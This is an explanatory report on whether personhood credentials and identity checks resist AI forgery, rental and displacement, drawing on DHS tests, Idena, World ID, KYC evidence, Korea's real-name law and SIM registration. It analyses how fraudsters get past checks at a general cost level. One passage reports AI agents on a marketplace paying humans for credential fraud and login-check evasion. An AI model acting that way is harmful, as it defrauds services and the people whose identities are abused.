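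Banks faced this problem before the new standard appeared. In an alert of 13 November 2024, FinCEN (2024) reported that financial firms had filed more suspicious activity reports about suspected deepfakes since 2023. Firms must send these confidential reports to the government. Criminals had used AI to alter or generate pictures for identity documents, sometimes combining them with stolen or invented personal details. Some had opened accounts this way and used them to receive and launder money from other frauds.

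The alert is good evidence that the attack works at real banks. It is little help in estimating how often, because it includes no count of such accounts and the firms only suspected that AI had produced the forgeries.

FinCEN also found that banks often detected the forgeries when they rechecked the documents a customer had used to open an account. In other cases, they investigated because they noticed unusual activity, such as money being sent out as soon as it arrived. A bank can therefore correct a bad decision made at enrolment. An issuer of personhood credentials would find this much harder because, to protect holders' privacy, it can't see where they use their credentials. Its first check therefore has to be better than a bank's.

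After a discussion at its June 2025 meetings, the FATF, which sets the international standard for bank checks, published *Horizon Scan AI and Deepfakes*. The first part uses deepfakes to examine weaknesses in the preventive systems of banks and other regulated firms. *FATF Publications*, a notice about the paper from Singapore's Ministry of Law, describes deepfakes as once rare and now increasingly prevalent. It warns that they can defeat biometric checks just as firms are coming to rely more on those checks.

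### How remote checks perform in tests

The best recent measurements come from the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, run by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). DHS tested commercial products separately on document checks, face matching and liveness detection, and set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each measure.

Document checks did worst. Seven products checked genuine licences and ID cards from Maryland and California, along with fakes supplied through a DHS investigations laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven accepted too many fakes and four rejected too many genuine documents. One product rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of the fakes.

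A product can also look excellent if you see only one of its error rates. Incode's product rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.79% of fakes, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. NIST's limit is generous, allowing an automated document check to accept up to 10% of fakes, yet at least two of the seven products exceeded it.

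It's hard to tell whether these products are improving. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes an earlier DHS round that tested 12 systems on 1,000 genuine cards and 1,000 fakes, but DHS did not release detailed results for the document checks.

Face matching went better. DHS tested 16 products with 1,632 volunteers and three models of phone, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten met every threshold and five met every goal. But when DHS compared people of similar demographic background, the median product's false-match rate rose elevenfold, and only seven of the 16 products kept their rate acceptable, as Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports. An average error rate therefore understates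 the risk if fraudsters can choose whom to impersonate.

Liveness detection fell in between. Active systems ask the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head, while passive ones only analyse the image. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives results for six active and 12 passive systems. Half of the active systems met at least the threshold for stopping attacks, but only one passive system did. That system, made by Paravision, let through 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of real people. One active system stopped every attack in the test but rejected about 6% of real people.

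These liveness tests used attacks shown to a camera, so they do not measure how the same products would handle video that bypasses the camera, which is the attack that most worries NIST. The tests show that remote checks already let some attacks through, but there is little public evidence of how much worse they perform against good AI forgeries.

### What the checks do to honest applicants

Tests in laboratory lighting also overstate how well these systems work. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive liveness systems on pictures of 634 volunteers taken in September 2024. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of real people. In office light, with staff guiding the volunteers, seven of the nine rejected fewer than 3% on every phone. Only four did so when volunteers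 took their own pictures with an automatic app, and only one did so in dim light. One system rejected 66% of the dim pictures from an iPhone, although it had accepted almost everyone in office light.

A complete identity check fails more often than its individual steps because each step can go wrong. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) had 3,991 people try five complete products on their own phones in 2023 and 2024. The best product rejected 10.5% of genuine users, three others rejected between 14% and 16%, and the worst rejected 53.1%. One of the five rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than its average. Participants never learned whether they had passed, so they had no reason to try again with a better picture, as real applicants would. The products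 may also have improved since. Still, even the best product's rejection rate was far above the 1% failure rate that NIST allows for face matching alone.

### When attempts become cheap

A worked example, with invented numbers, shows why a small error rate can still be a large problem. Suppose fraudsters make 200,000 attempts to enrol with a personhood issuer, and its whole check wrongly accepts 1% of them. The issuer then grants

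200,000 × 0.01 = 2,000 false credentials.

A decent remote check could plausibly let through 1% of fraudulent attempts. NIST allows a document check to accept 10% of fakes and requires liveness detection to let through fewer than 7% of attacks. If an attacker had to beat both and the two failed independently, just under 0.7% of attempts would succeed. But an attacker may only have to beat the document check, because a forger who uses their own face can pass the liveness check.

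Suppose each attempt costs $10 in forged papers and labour, so the 200,000 attempts cost $2 million. Automation then lowers the cost of each attempt, and the fraudsters still spend $2 million.

| Cost of one attempt | Attempts for $2 million | False credentials at 1% | Cost of each false credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 200,000 | 2,000 | $1,000 |
| $1 | 2 million | 20,000 | $100 |
| 10 cents | 20 million | 200,000 | $10 |

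In general, a false credential costs the price of an attempt divided by the acceptance rate. The issuer's check is equally accurate in all three rows. To hold the number of false credentials at 2,000, the issuer would have to cut its acceptance rate to 0.1% when attempts cost $1, and to 0.01% when they cost 10 cents. AI can therefore undermine a remote check by making attempts cheaper, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

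Fraudsters would also have to be willing to pay that price. Few spammers would buy credentials at $1,000 each, but many more might at $10, which is still 125 times the 8 cents that the cheapest fake-account verifications cost in the University of Cambridge index. Even a credential that fraudsters can sometimes obtain could therefore be a considerable improvement on verification by text message.

The table overstates a fraudster's chances in one way and understates them in another. Fraudsters can't keep trying forever, because each attempt needs a new identity. An issuer can limit how many identities they can supply by requiring a valid government number or comparing faces across all applicants. It can also watch for many applications from one device or in a short time, as NIST recommends. But the 1% acceptance rate is an average over good and bad forgeries. If one technique in a hundred works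 reliably, a fraudster who finds it will use only that one, and the acceptance rate will climb towards 100% until the issuer notices.

Retries make the trade-off harder. If ten million honest people applied and the issuer's check was as good as the best one Fatima and colleagues tested, about 1.05 million would fail on their first attempt, and the issuer would have to let them try again. If every applicant got up to three tries, and each fraudulent try had an independent 1% chance of success, the 200,000 fraudulent applicants would get about 5,940 false credentials instead of 2,000.

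### Enrolling in person

The same arithmetic supports meeting applicants in person. Software can submit a million applications overnight, but it can't attend an appointment. If one impostor can manage five appointments a day, 200,000 attempts take 40,000 days of work, and each visit carries some risk of arrest. If the issuer also compares faces or irises across applicants, the same impostor should fail on the second visit. Because the issuer supplies the camera, an impostor has no obvious way to substitute forged video, and a trained agent can examine the document by hand. Adler and colleagues, whose scheme depends on an offline step, urge standards bodies to reconsider their confidence in selfie-based checks.

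The argument for in-person enrolment is about cost and scale more than accuracy. The DHS tests covered only remote checks, so they can't show that clerks spot good fake licences more often than software does. In-person enrolment also relies on staff who can take bribes. NIST requires providers to guard against collusion by their own staff, since a corrupt agent could approve many false applicants without any forgery.

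In-person proofing is also expensive. If each appointment took half an hour of an agent's time, enrolling ten million people would take five million hours, or about 2,800 full-time staff for a year, not counting rent or equipment. Applicants would have to travel, and some can't. NIST lets trained referees and people who know the applicant help in difficult cases at the lower levels. Remote proofing became popular partly because, as Fatima and colleagues point out, it spares people a trip to a government office.

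Copying IAL3 exactly would also reduce privacy, because the provider must keep a biometric sample from every person it enrols so that it can recognise them later. An issuer of personhood credentials could hold the meeting and discard the sample, but it would then fall short of IAL3 and need another way to recognise people who came back.

A cheaper option is to reuse a past meeting, such as the one behind a passport or other superior evidence. A better image generator doesn't help forge the digital signature on such evidence, for example on a passport chip, because the signature doesn't depend on how the document looks. The issuer would still need to know that the person presenting the passport is its owner, which for most passports means comparing faces again. With a driving licence or state identity record on a phone, the issuer can avoid the face comparison by asking the holder to unlock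 it, though the owner may have given someone else both the phone and the PIN.

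## Can a verified credential be sold, rented or taken over?

An identity check establishes who is applying for an account, but it does not stop that person from handing the account to someone else later. Banks face this problem with money mules, people whose genuine accounts criminals use to move money, with or without their knowledge. Better forgery detection does not catch mules, because their passports are real and their faces match the photos.

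### Money mules

Recruiters find mules through job adverts for home-based "payment agents", social media posts that promise quick cash, and friends who have already worked as mules. Some mules believe they work for a real company, or are doing a favour for someone they met on a dating site. Others know what is going on, or prefer not to ask. The mule receives a transfer, keeps a cut or a flat fee, and sends the rest to another account or turns it into cash or cryptocurrency. A mule may instead sell the recruiter a bank card and login details and never handle the money.

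In 2023 a police operation coordinated by Europol identified 10,759 money mules and 474 recruiters, or about 23 mules per recruiter, and led to 1,013 arrests. In Britain, banks and other firms that share fraud data through Cifas reported about 37,000 accounts that showed signs of mule activity that year. Both figures leave out undetected mules, and the British figure may include some innocent customers.

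Banks catch mules by monitoring accounts after they open. Warning signs include an account that has held little for months but receives a large transfer and is emptied within the hour, one phone operating several customers' accounts, or a report of a payment from a victim's bank. The Reserve Bank of India's innovation arm built software called MuleHunter.AI to spot such patterns, and in December 2024 it was testing the software with two large state-owned banks.

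A bank that detects a money mule can close the account and report the mule. An issuer of personhood credentials can't see its holders' activity the way a bank can, and a website's operator sees only what happens on that site.

### Paid puzzle-solvers and phone codes

Websites have faced a similar problem with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles in which visitors read distorted letters or pick out traffic lights. Spammers paid workers to solve them. Porcelli notes that by 2010, resellers sold this labour for as little as one dollar per thousand puzzles. A solved puzzle showed that a person had been involved, but the visitor could have paid a stranger to solve it.

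Phone verification produced a larger market. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the University of Cambridge index of fake-account sellers, which covers 197 countries. According to the university's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia over the year to July 2025, but 26 cents in the US, 10 cents in the UK and 8 cents in Russia.

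A working account can cost much more than the advertised price of a verification code if the codes often fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one big provider's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At 26 cents a code, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first provider and 29 cents from the second. Much of the difference comes from the type of phone number. Platforms have learned to recognise many cheap virtual numbers, but a number on a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's.

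Location can also affect the price. In the month before 61 national elections, the price of fake accounts rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, where other users can see the country of a phone number. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily comment on an election in another. A service that accepted only credentials issued in its own country might force buyers to pay people there, which would cost more in a rich country than a poor one.

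### Idena's puppeteers

Idena, a small blockchain network launched in August 2019, verified people much more directly than a phone number can. It aimed to give every member one account, one vote and one share of the rewards. It required no documents or biometrics, but every one to three weeks all members had to log in at the same time and solve six picture puzzles in two minutes. The pictures in each puzzle told a story in one order but made no sense in another. Because everyone took the test at once and had so little time, most people could keep up only one account, though a few very quick solvers might manage two or three.

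Idena's test kept bots out at least until May 2022, when the period studied in *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) ends. The paper combines Idena's public transaction records with community discussions and private messages from people who ran groups of accounts. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and both he and Berman hold its tokens, so they had a stake in the network, but the findings are unflattering to it.

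The first warning was that many accounts were sending their rewards to the same address at the same moment. Then modified versions of Idena's software appeared that let people solve the puzzles while hiding from them the private key, the secret code that controls an account. In December 2020 a Russian operator admitted to finding more than 500 people willing to solve the puzzles for local currency or recruit others to do so. Ohlhaver and colleagues call such operators puppeteers. Some of their "puppets" never knew that a key existed, and others knew the key but not its value.

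Idena's warnings to the puppets on the puzzle screen had little effect. In March 2021 it decided to bring the groups into the open by letting an operator run many accounts through one computer as a declared pool. The operator did not need the members' keys, but the whole pool got only one vote. This made pools visible but also cheaper to run. Between June 2021 and May 2022, accounts outside any pool fell from 62% of the network to 27%, while pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61%.

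The researchers then examined by hand all 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. They looked for accounts that acted at the same time or in immediate succession, and for members' money going to the operator, including money earned before they joined. With minor exceptions, every pool showed all the signs that an outsider held the members' keys. Transfers between pools suggested that the 31 pools belonged to 23 operators.

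In May 2022 those 23 operators controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts (about 6,000) and about 48% of its rewards. The three largest controlled 19% of the accounts. The true share may be higher, because the researchers did not examine another 84 pools of between 15 and 100 accounts.

There is strong evidence that operators held the keys, but weaker evidence that members did not understand the arrangement. Ohlhaver and colleagues infer that members did not understand it partly because they found no adverts for key-keeping services and no complaints from members about broken bargains. Some members may have been glad to let someone else deal with the software. Either way, the outcome is the same for a website that wants to count people, because one operator controls many votes.

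In the later period an account earned only about $2 to $14 per round, for at most half an hour's work. Operators in Indonesia and Russia had confirmed that they paid people. The researchers put the median hourly wage at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, so an operator could match local wages and keep most of the reward.

Idena made it hard to sell an account outright. It locked a fifth of each account's rewards, and withdrawing them cancelled the account, so a seller could take the buyer's money and then withdraw the rewards. The buyer also needed a person to pass the next round of puzzles. Operators responded by paying people for their time and controlling the keys themselves.

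Idena was a small network that paid its members, so its experience is not a reason to expect puppeteers to control 40% of a state's credentials. It does show that people can rent out credentials on a large scale even when a system repeatedly checks for a living person.

### The trade in World ID accounts

World IDs, which are issued after an iris scan, were sold on a black market before the project's token launched. According to The Block's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023), a Chinese news site reported in May 2023 that people in China, who could not yet enrol there, were buying iris scans taken in Cambodia and Africa for as little as $30. The company confirmed the trade but not the price. It said that people had been paid to sign up for a World ID that then went to someone else's app. It put the number at "a few hundred instances", a tiny share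 of the 1.7 million people then enrolled, but it could count only the cases it had noticed.

In these cases the credential passed to the buyer during enrolment. The iris was genuine and new to the system, and the Orb worked correctly. World responded by adjusting the sign-up process and replacing fixed QR codes with changing ones, which presumably makes it harder to enrol with a code sent by a buyer abroad. World also said that a seller could reclaim a World ID by returning to an Orb, but conceded that its precautions did not fully prevent collusion.

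The allegations returned in 2026, when *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water* (Basu, 2026) reported that the crypto investigator ZachXBT had warned of a black market in verified accounts. Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics* adds that he shared a screenshot of accounts on offer for as little as 50 cents. The screenshot is weak evidence that the accounts worked. They may not have been verified by an Orb, since World also offers a selfie check, which Biometric Update describes as its lowest level of assurance. The $30 figure is old and second-hand, but it comes from a trade that the company acknowledged.

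### What a rented identity has to earn

Someone who rents identities makes money when each one earns more than its rent, its running costs and the expected loss from bans. Suppose a person charges K dollars for the use of m identities on a site, and each identity costs c to run. Each would earn v if left alone, but the site bans a share p of them before they earn anything. Renting pays when

v > K/m + c + p × v.

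If K is $30, m is 7 and there are no running costs, the rent is $4.29 per identity. Each identity must earn more than that if the site bans none of them, and more than $8.57 if it bans half.

Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, analyse what happens when one resource, such as a phone number, supports several identities. If each resource supports up to m of them, the cheapest way to get g identities costs

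K × ⌈g/m⌉ + g × c,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Now suppose that the issuers a site accepts allow each person seven identities. An operator who wants 10,000 needs 10,000/7, or at least 1,429 people. At $30 each, they cost $42,870. A site that assumed every false identity would cost $30 would expect a bill of $300,000, seven times too high. On published phone-verification prices, Maleki and colleagues found that this kind of mistake overstates an attacker's costs by a factor of between 1.6 and 4.3.

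The example may underestimate the operator's costs, because getting seven credentials from seven issuers requires enrolling seven times, and people would probably want more than $30 for that. The example fits better where a site lets people open several accounts with one credential.

| Source of the identity | Price of one | Price of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| British phone verification | $0.10 | $1,000 |
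| American phone verification | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| Australian phone verification | $3.24 | $32,400 |
| Person rented for $30, seven identities | $4.29 | $42,870 |
| Japanese phone verification | $4.93 | $49,300 |
| Person rented for $30, one identity | $30 | $300,000 |

If each person could hold seven identities, renting one would cost over 40 times as much as a British phone verification but slightly less than a Japanese one. The limit on identities per person therefore matters as much as the quality of the check.

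The operator can also spread the rent over several websites. Vendors of phone codes already do this. They recover the cost of a SIM card by selling codes for popular platforms such as Facebook and Telegram, then use the same card to sell codes for hundreds of others. A rented person who supplied seven identities on each of ten sites would cost 43 cents per identity. Unlinkable pseudonyms would keep the sites from detecting that they shared a rented person. In Porcelli's scheme, an honest browser uses each token only once so that sites cannot link its visits. A renter's customer doesn't need that privacy and can present the same tokens at every site that accepts them.

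The $30 rent could also fall. If people accepted $2, the low end of what an Idena account earned per round, renting credentials from the 1,429 people would cost $2,858. The price would depend largely on what else people use the credential for. Those who enrolled only for a reward give up little by selling it. People who need it for their own bank, email and forums would want more for an outright sale, but they might still rent it out for use on sites they never visit.

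Even so, rent of a few dollars would stop some abuse. The University of Cambridge cites an earlier finding that about ten dollars buys 200 fake comments on a typical social media post, or 5 cents each. A spammer who rented an identity for $4.29 would have to post about 86 comments at that price to cover the rent. Renting identities to post spam would be unprofitable on a site that usually catches spammers after ten comments.

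The rent would do much less to deter someone who expects a large return from each identity, such as a romance scammer who can take thousands of dollars from one victim. It also wouldn't stop a government or company that wants to swing an online vote and can easily afford $43,000. Finding 1,429 people is a nuisance, since some will cheat the operator or talk to the police, but it is feasible, as an Indonesian operator on Idena showed by running more than 1,400 paid accounts.

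A nullifier lets a site ban the person, which makes recruitment harder because the operator has to find someone new. If the site bans half of the 1,429 people every month, the operator will need about 9,300 different people in the first year to keep the operation at full size. Porcelli's current token scheme lacks this advantage because a banned visitor can return with a new token.

### Ways to stop a transfer, and what they cost

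Theft is easier to fight than rental because a victim will help recover the credential. Someone who rents out a credential instead helps the person using it, and can answer security questions, unlock the phone or sit in front of the camera when asked.

The simplest defence against rental is to allow fewer identities per person. In the example above, a limit of one would raise the price of 10,000 identities from $42,870 to $300,000. Maleki and colleagues point out that such a cap need not add any cost for an honest user who wants only one identity. Raising the price of the resource itself, for example by requiring a more expensive phone contract, can burden honest users more than attackers, who spread the cost over many identities.

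A strict cap on accounts per person also harms some people, such as those who keep separate accounts for work and for a private illness. A site that lowers the cap by accepting only one issuer also gives that issuer the power that Adler and colleagues wanted to divide among several.

**Repeated face checks.** World developed Face Auth, which compares the user's face with the one the Orb recorded. According to The Defiant's *Worldcoin pilots Face Auth account verification to prevent fraud*, it is meant to stop someone who has stolen or bought a phone from using the World ID on it. It should work well against an ordinary thief, but a seller can agree to show their face whenever the buyer needs it, much as Idena's puppets turned up for every round. The comparison also happens on the user's own phone, and Ohlhaver and colleagues note that World admits in its white paper that it can't be sure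 the phone runs the right code or its camera shows a real scene.

More frequent checks also wrongly reject more honest users. If a weekly face check wrongly rejected 1% of honest users each time, and its errors were independent, about 41% of honest users would be rejected at least once a year. The phone or the issuer must also keep a record of each user's face for comparison, which would add biometric data to a credential based on a document or on social ties.

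Device binding ties a credential to a secret key that never leaves one phone. A buyer can't copy the key, so they need either the phone itself or a seller who will approve requests remotely. Operators can also rent access to phones, and vendors of phone verification codes already manage banks of thousands of SIM cards. Device binding is also inconvenient for honest people, who break or replace their phones and want to use a laptop as well.

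World has moved away from strict device binding. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* describes a change in April 2026 from a credential tied to the device used at enrolment to a recoverable account that works on several devices. This is much more convenient, but someone can now control a World ID without having that original device.

**Revocation and reissue.** Buyers should pay less for a credential that the seller can cancel and replace. World was relying on this argument in 2023, but Ohlhaver and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, it had not implemented reissue by December of that year. People who lose a credential through theft or threats also need reissue. But a dishonest owner could sell a World ID, reclaim it and sell it again. And anyone who fooled an Orb with a copy of another person's iris could use reissue to take over that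 person's World ID.

The issuer may also have trouble knowing whose credential to revoke. In Porcelli's scheme, a site that sees abuse can't tell which holder is responsible, and the issuer, which knows its holders, can't see what they do. The issuer can only refuse to give someone more tokens, based on the pattern of their requests. If sites could report abusers by a traceable number, the issuer could identify them, but it would also learn where people use their credentials. A government could also use the power to revoke to silence critics.

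Short validity periods make abuse more expensive but don't end it. If a credential lasts only a month, a buyer has to keep paying the holder to renew it. At $30 a month, the 1,429 people in the example would cost about $514,000 a year, instead of a single payment of $42,870. Idena required renewal even more often, and operators hired people for every round.

How much renewal burdens honest users depends on how it works. In Porcelli's scheme, it is little trouble because a browser can collect new tokens with one request to the wallet. Idena required everyone to log in at the same fixed time, which was the middle of the night for some members, and those who missed several rounds could lose their account and locked rewards. Renewing at an office would be safer than renewing by phone but far more burdensome.

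**Penalties for sellers.** Idena's locked rewards penalised selling without a court by giving each party a way to cheat the other. Porcelli describes a similar idea, not yet implemented, in which a seller who helps a buyer use a token risks letting the buyer steal the secret behind it. That would deter sellers who value the secret, but would do little to deter an Idena puppet who never knew it existed. Another design reveals the owner's identity if anyone uses a credential more than a set number of times in one place. This would catch renting only when use exceeds the limit, and a faulty app could reveal an honest user's identity.

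Authorities can punish a seller only if they know who the seller is, and in banking they usually do. An issuer could make sellers of its credential as easy to trace only by weakening the privacy that distinguishes the credential from a bank account. Punishing individual sellers may also be unfair. Ohlhaver and colleagues found a video from an Egyptian pool that showed children taking part, who may have thought it was a game. Pursuing the operators makes more sense because they are fewer and earn more, but they can work across borders. After Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, phone-code vendors stopped selling Russian verifications in September 2025, but vendors based in Russia kept selling verifications for other countries.

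### Rental and delegation look the same

Many people will want an AI agent to use their credential for them. Suppose Ana asks an assistant to buy a concert ticket, and it uses one of her tokens to enter the ticket site. Now suppose a ticket tout pays her $5 to let his program use one of her tokens there. In both cases, a program does the browsing and the site receives a valid token from an issuer it trusts. The cases differ in who pays whom and who gets the ticket, but the token doesn't include that information.

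Porcelli reaches the same conclusion about what he calls the renter, a person who sells the use of their tokens. His scheme accepts programs that act for a person, so a rented token breaks none of its rules. Researchers who studied Idena had the same difficulty, even with a public record of every transaction. A group of accounts that all paid one address could have been a willing cooperative or a set of puppets, and the researchers had to look for evidence outside the network to judge which was more likely.

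The scheme can limit how much Ana has to sell. With a quota of 200 sessions a month, she could sell 150 and hardly notice. If each person could appear only once per site, she would have to give up her own place on the ticket site for the period she rented it out. This would discourage her from renting out access to sites she uses, but she would lose nothing by renting out her place on a forum in a language she can't read.

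World and Okta's plan to limit agent traffic per person has the same weakness. The crypto news site ForkLog reports that Okta's product, Human Principal, would let developers check whether a real person is behind an agent. But the check would not show whether the agent was working for that person or for someone who had paid to use that person's credential.

AI agents may also make rental easier to organise. Porcelli cites Mehta's study of a marketplace where AI agents offer to pay human workers. About a third of the offers came through programmatic channels, and the tasks included credential fraud and getting around login checks, at a median price of $25. The hard part of renting 1,429 people has been finding, instructing and paying them, and software could do much of that work.

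A service could forbid delegation and demand a live face check before every important action. That would stop a tout's program from working alone, though the tout could still pay Ana to look into the camera. It would also stop Ana's own assistant and make it harder for someone to manage a disabled relative's accounts.

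## Did identity checks reduce fraud, or move it?

When a check makes one kind of crime harder, some offenders give up and others switch to a different method, target or place, which criminologists call displacement. Because of displacement, a check can stop every attack aimed at it and still leave the total amount of fraud almost unchanged. KYC rules have existed for decades, but nobody can say confidently how much crime they have prevented. Payment cards, phone registration and online age checks provide better evidence of how people respond when a check blocks one route.

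### What KYC has done to crime

KYC is one part of a larger set of money-laundering controls, and researchers have mostly studied the whole set. The controls recover very little money for what they cost. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated that they affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the sums behind this estimate: authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, or about $100 for every dollar recovered. Pol warns that the data are poorly validated and that the findings can't be definitive.

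In an earlier UN drugs office report, *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking*, Pietschmann and Walker (2011) estimated that $1.6 trillion was available for laundering in 2009. They thought that authorities seized much less than 1% of laundered money, probably around 0.2%. That would be about $3.2 billion, close to Pol's figure, so their percentage is slightly higher mainly because Pol divides by a larger total. Nobody knows the true total, but even if it were half of what Pol assumed, the share recovered would still be only 0.2%.

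The cost estimates are also rough. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) cites a range of $200 billion to $400 billion a year, from a survey published by LexisNexis, which sells compliance tools. *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, from the British security think tank RUSI, puts spending in 2023 at over $200 billion. These sums include monitoring and reporting, so the identity checks alone cost less.

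Seizures don't measure deterrence. If a drug dealer never tries to open an account because the bank would ask questions, there is nothing to seize. Fracassi and colleagues point out that the controls probably discourage some crime and push criminals into slower, more expensive ways of moving money. They cite research from Colombia in which tougher enforcement reduced criminals' bank deposits.

Nazzari and Reuter (2025), however, reviewed the research in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* and found no evidence that laundering had become harder or more expensive, as it should have if deterrence were large, or that it was declining. They did find that the system helps the police. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), the reports that banks file add details or supporting evidence to investigations of drug traffickers,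 human smugglers and others who launder large sums. *Are Higher Suspicious Transaction Report Volumes Associated with More Future Money-Laundering Convictions?* (2025) also found that, in the European Union, countries and years with more reports had more convictions later, though twice as many reports went with fewer than twice as many convictions.

### Why a clean comparison is so hard

The ideal experiment would impose KYC rules on countries chosen at random, but nearly every country already has them. The countries that comply best also tend to be large and rich, which affects their crime rates independently of the rules.

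Fracassi and colleagues partly solved this problem. The FATF evaluates each country only about once a decade, on a schedule it sets in advance, and countries make over 85% of their improvements in the three years after the evaluation report. They therefore compared each country under evaluation with five similar countries that were not. Detected money-laundering cases rose by 31%, but the study found no measurable effect over the next four years on drug prices, overdoses, human trafficking, corruption or fraud. Cross-border trade fell by 3.7%, although foreign investment rose by 8.1%.

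The 31% rise shows that more laundering was detected, not that less took place, and some of the rise may come from police working harder while the FATF is watching. The lack of an effect on other crimes is weak evidence that the controls fail, because crime data are noisy and four years may be too short to show an effect. Tighter controls can also uncover crimes that would otherwise have stayed hidden, which would mask a real fall in crime.

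Displacement can distort the comparison in the other direction. If launderers leave a strict country for a lax one, laundering falls in the first and rises in the second. A researcher who compares the two will see a large benefit from strict rules, even though the launderers have only moved.

The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found the effectiveness of US anti-money-laundering efforts to be unknown. The agencies involved share no overall goal and don't collect or assess the information that would show progress. Paperwork is poor evidence that a bank's controls work. TD Bank's programme looked adequate on paper, but the bank failed to monitor $18.3 trillion of transactions over ten years and pleaded guilty to a money-laundering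 conspiracy in October 2024. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed judging banks more by results and less by procedure.

The evidence that criminals adapt is better. GI ACE's *Fighting illicit financial flows* (2026), a summary of a research programme, lists four main themes, including that criminals adapt quickly to new laws and enforcement and that controls work unevenly. Adaptation is easier to see outside banking, where a new check often started on a known date and someone counted what happened next.

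### Real names in South Korea

In July 2007 South Korea began requiring large websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted a comment. The government wanted to curb libel, rumours and abuse after several celebrity suicides that many people blamed on malicious comments. Sites checked each user's resident registration number, roughly equivalent to an American Social Security number. Users could still post under nicknames, which hid their identity from other readers but not from the site.

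According to Poynter (2012), the law first applied to sites with more than 300,000 visitors, and the government later lowered the threshold to 100,000. KEI's *Calls to Ban Anonymous Online Comments Contradict Court Precedent* puts the number of covered sites at around 150.

The law hardly reduced abuse. Poynter reports that a study by the Korean communications regulator found a decrease of only 0.9 percentage points. The share of comments that were malicious fell from 13.9% in 2007 to 13.0% in 2008, a relative drop of about one-fifteenth.

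*An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of the Real-Name System* (Woo, Na and Choi, 2010) compared what people wrote before and after Korea's real-name law. Fewer people took part, they posted and commented less, and they deleted more of what they had written. But slander and swearing did not decrease. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that abuse would have risen without the law, but the figures show no sign of the large improvement the government had hoped for.

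Infopackets' *'Real Name Only' Policy Killed in South Korea* reports that some abusive commenters moved to foreign news sites, which were exempt. In April 2009, Google switched off uploads and comments on YouTube's Korean site rather than verify its users, but Koreans could still post by choosing another country in their settings. People could clearly leave, but there is no good count of how many did.

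The checks also required websites to handle data that thieves wanted. In July 2011, hackers took the details of about 35 million users, in a country of about 50 million people, from Nate and Cyworld, a portal and a social network run by SK Communications. The stolen data included names, phone numbers and resident registration numbers, although the company said it had encrypted the registration numbers. A thief who could read them would have had the information needed to pass the real-name check. Many websites had collected these numbers before 2007, but the law gave them another reason to keep doing so.

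On 23 August 2012, South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down the law requiring real names online. Lee (2012), in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*, reports that all eight judges agreed the law undermined free speech because people who feared punishment would not voice dissent. The court also found no evidence of a meaningful fall in illegal posts and noted that users had moved to foreign sites. *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (Constitutional Court of Korea, 2021) ended a separate real-name rule for political comments on news sites during elections.

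A personhood credential would avoid some of this harm, because a site would hold no registration numbers for hackers to take. But better privacy would not stop commenters from moving to another site. The Korean experience also casts doubt on the idea that people behave well once they have proved they are real, since most of the abuse came from real people.

### Compulsory SIM registration

Many governments require people to show identification when they buy a prepaid SIM card, hoping to make it harder for extortionists, kidnappers and scammers to call anonymously. By July 2013, at least 80 countries had such a rule or were actively considering one, according to GSMA's *The Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Card Users* (2013). That report found no evidence that registration reduces crime, and GSMA's *Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Cards* (2016) repeated the finding.

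The GSMA represents mobile operators, which have to pay for registration, so it has a reason to doubt the benefits. But others without that interest reached similar conclusions. After the July 2005 London bombings, a British group that included police and intelligence agencies concluded that compulsory registration would bring investigators no significant new benefits. In 2012 the European Commission asked member states for evidence and found none that justified a common EU rule.

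Mexico introduced SIM card registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later. The Senate cited a 40% increase in daily extortion calls and an 8% increase in kidnappings between 2009 and 2010. Organised crime in Mexico was growing more violent at the time, so these figures don't show that registration made things worse, but they do make a large benefit unlikely. The Senate also thought it naive to expect criminals to use SIM cards registered in their own names. Criminals could steal a phone, register with false details or bring in a SIM from abroad, and operators' thousands of sales agents couldn't always check what customers told them.

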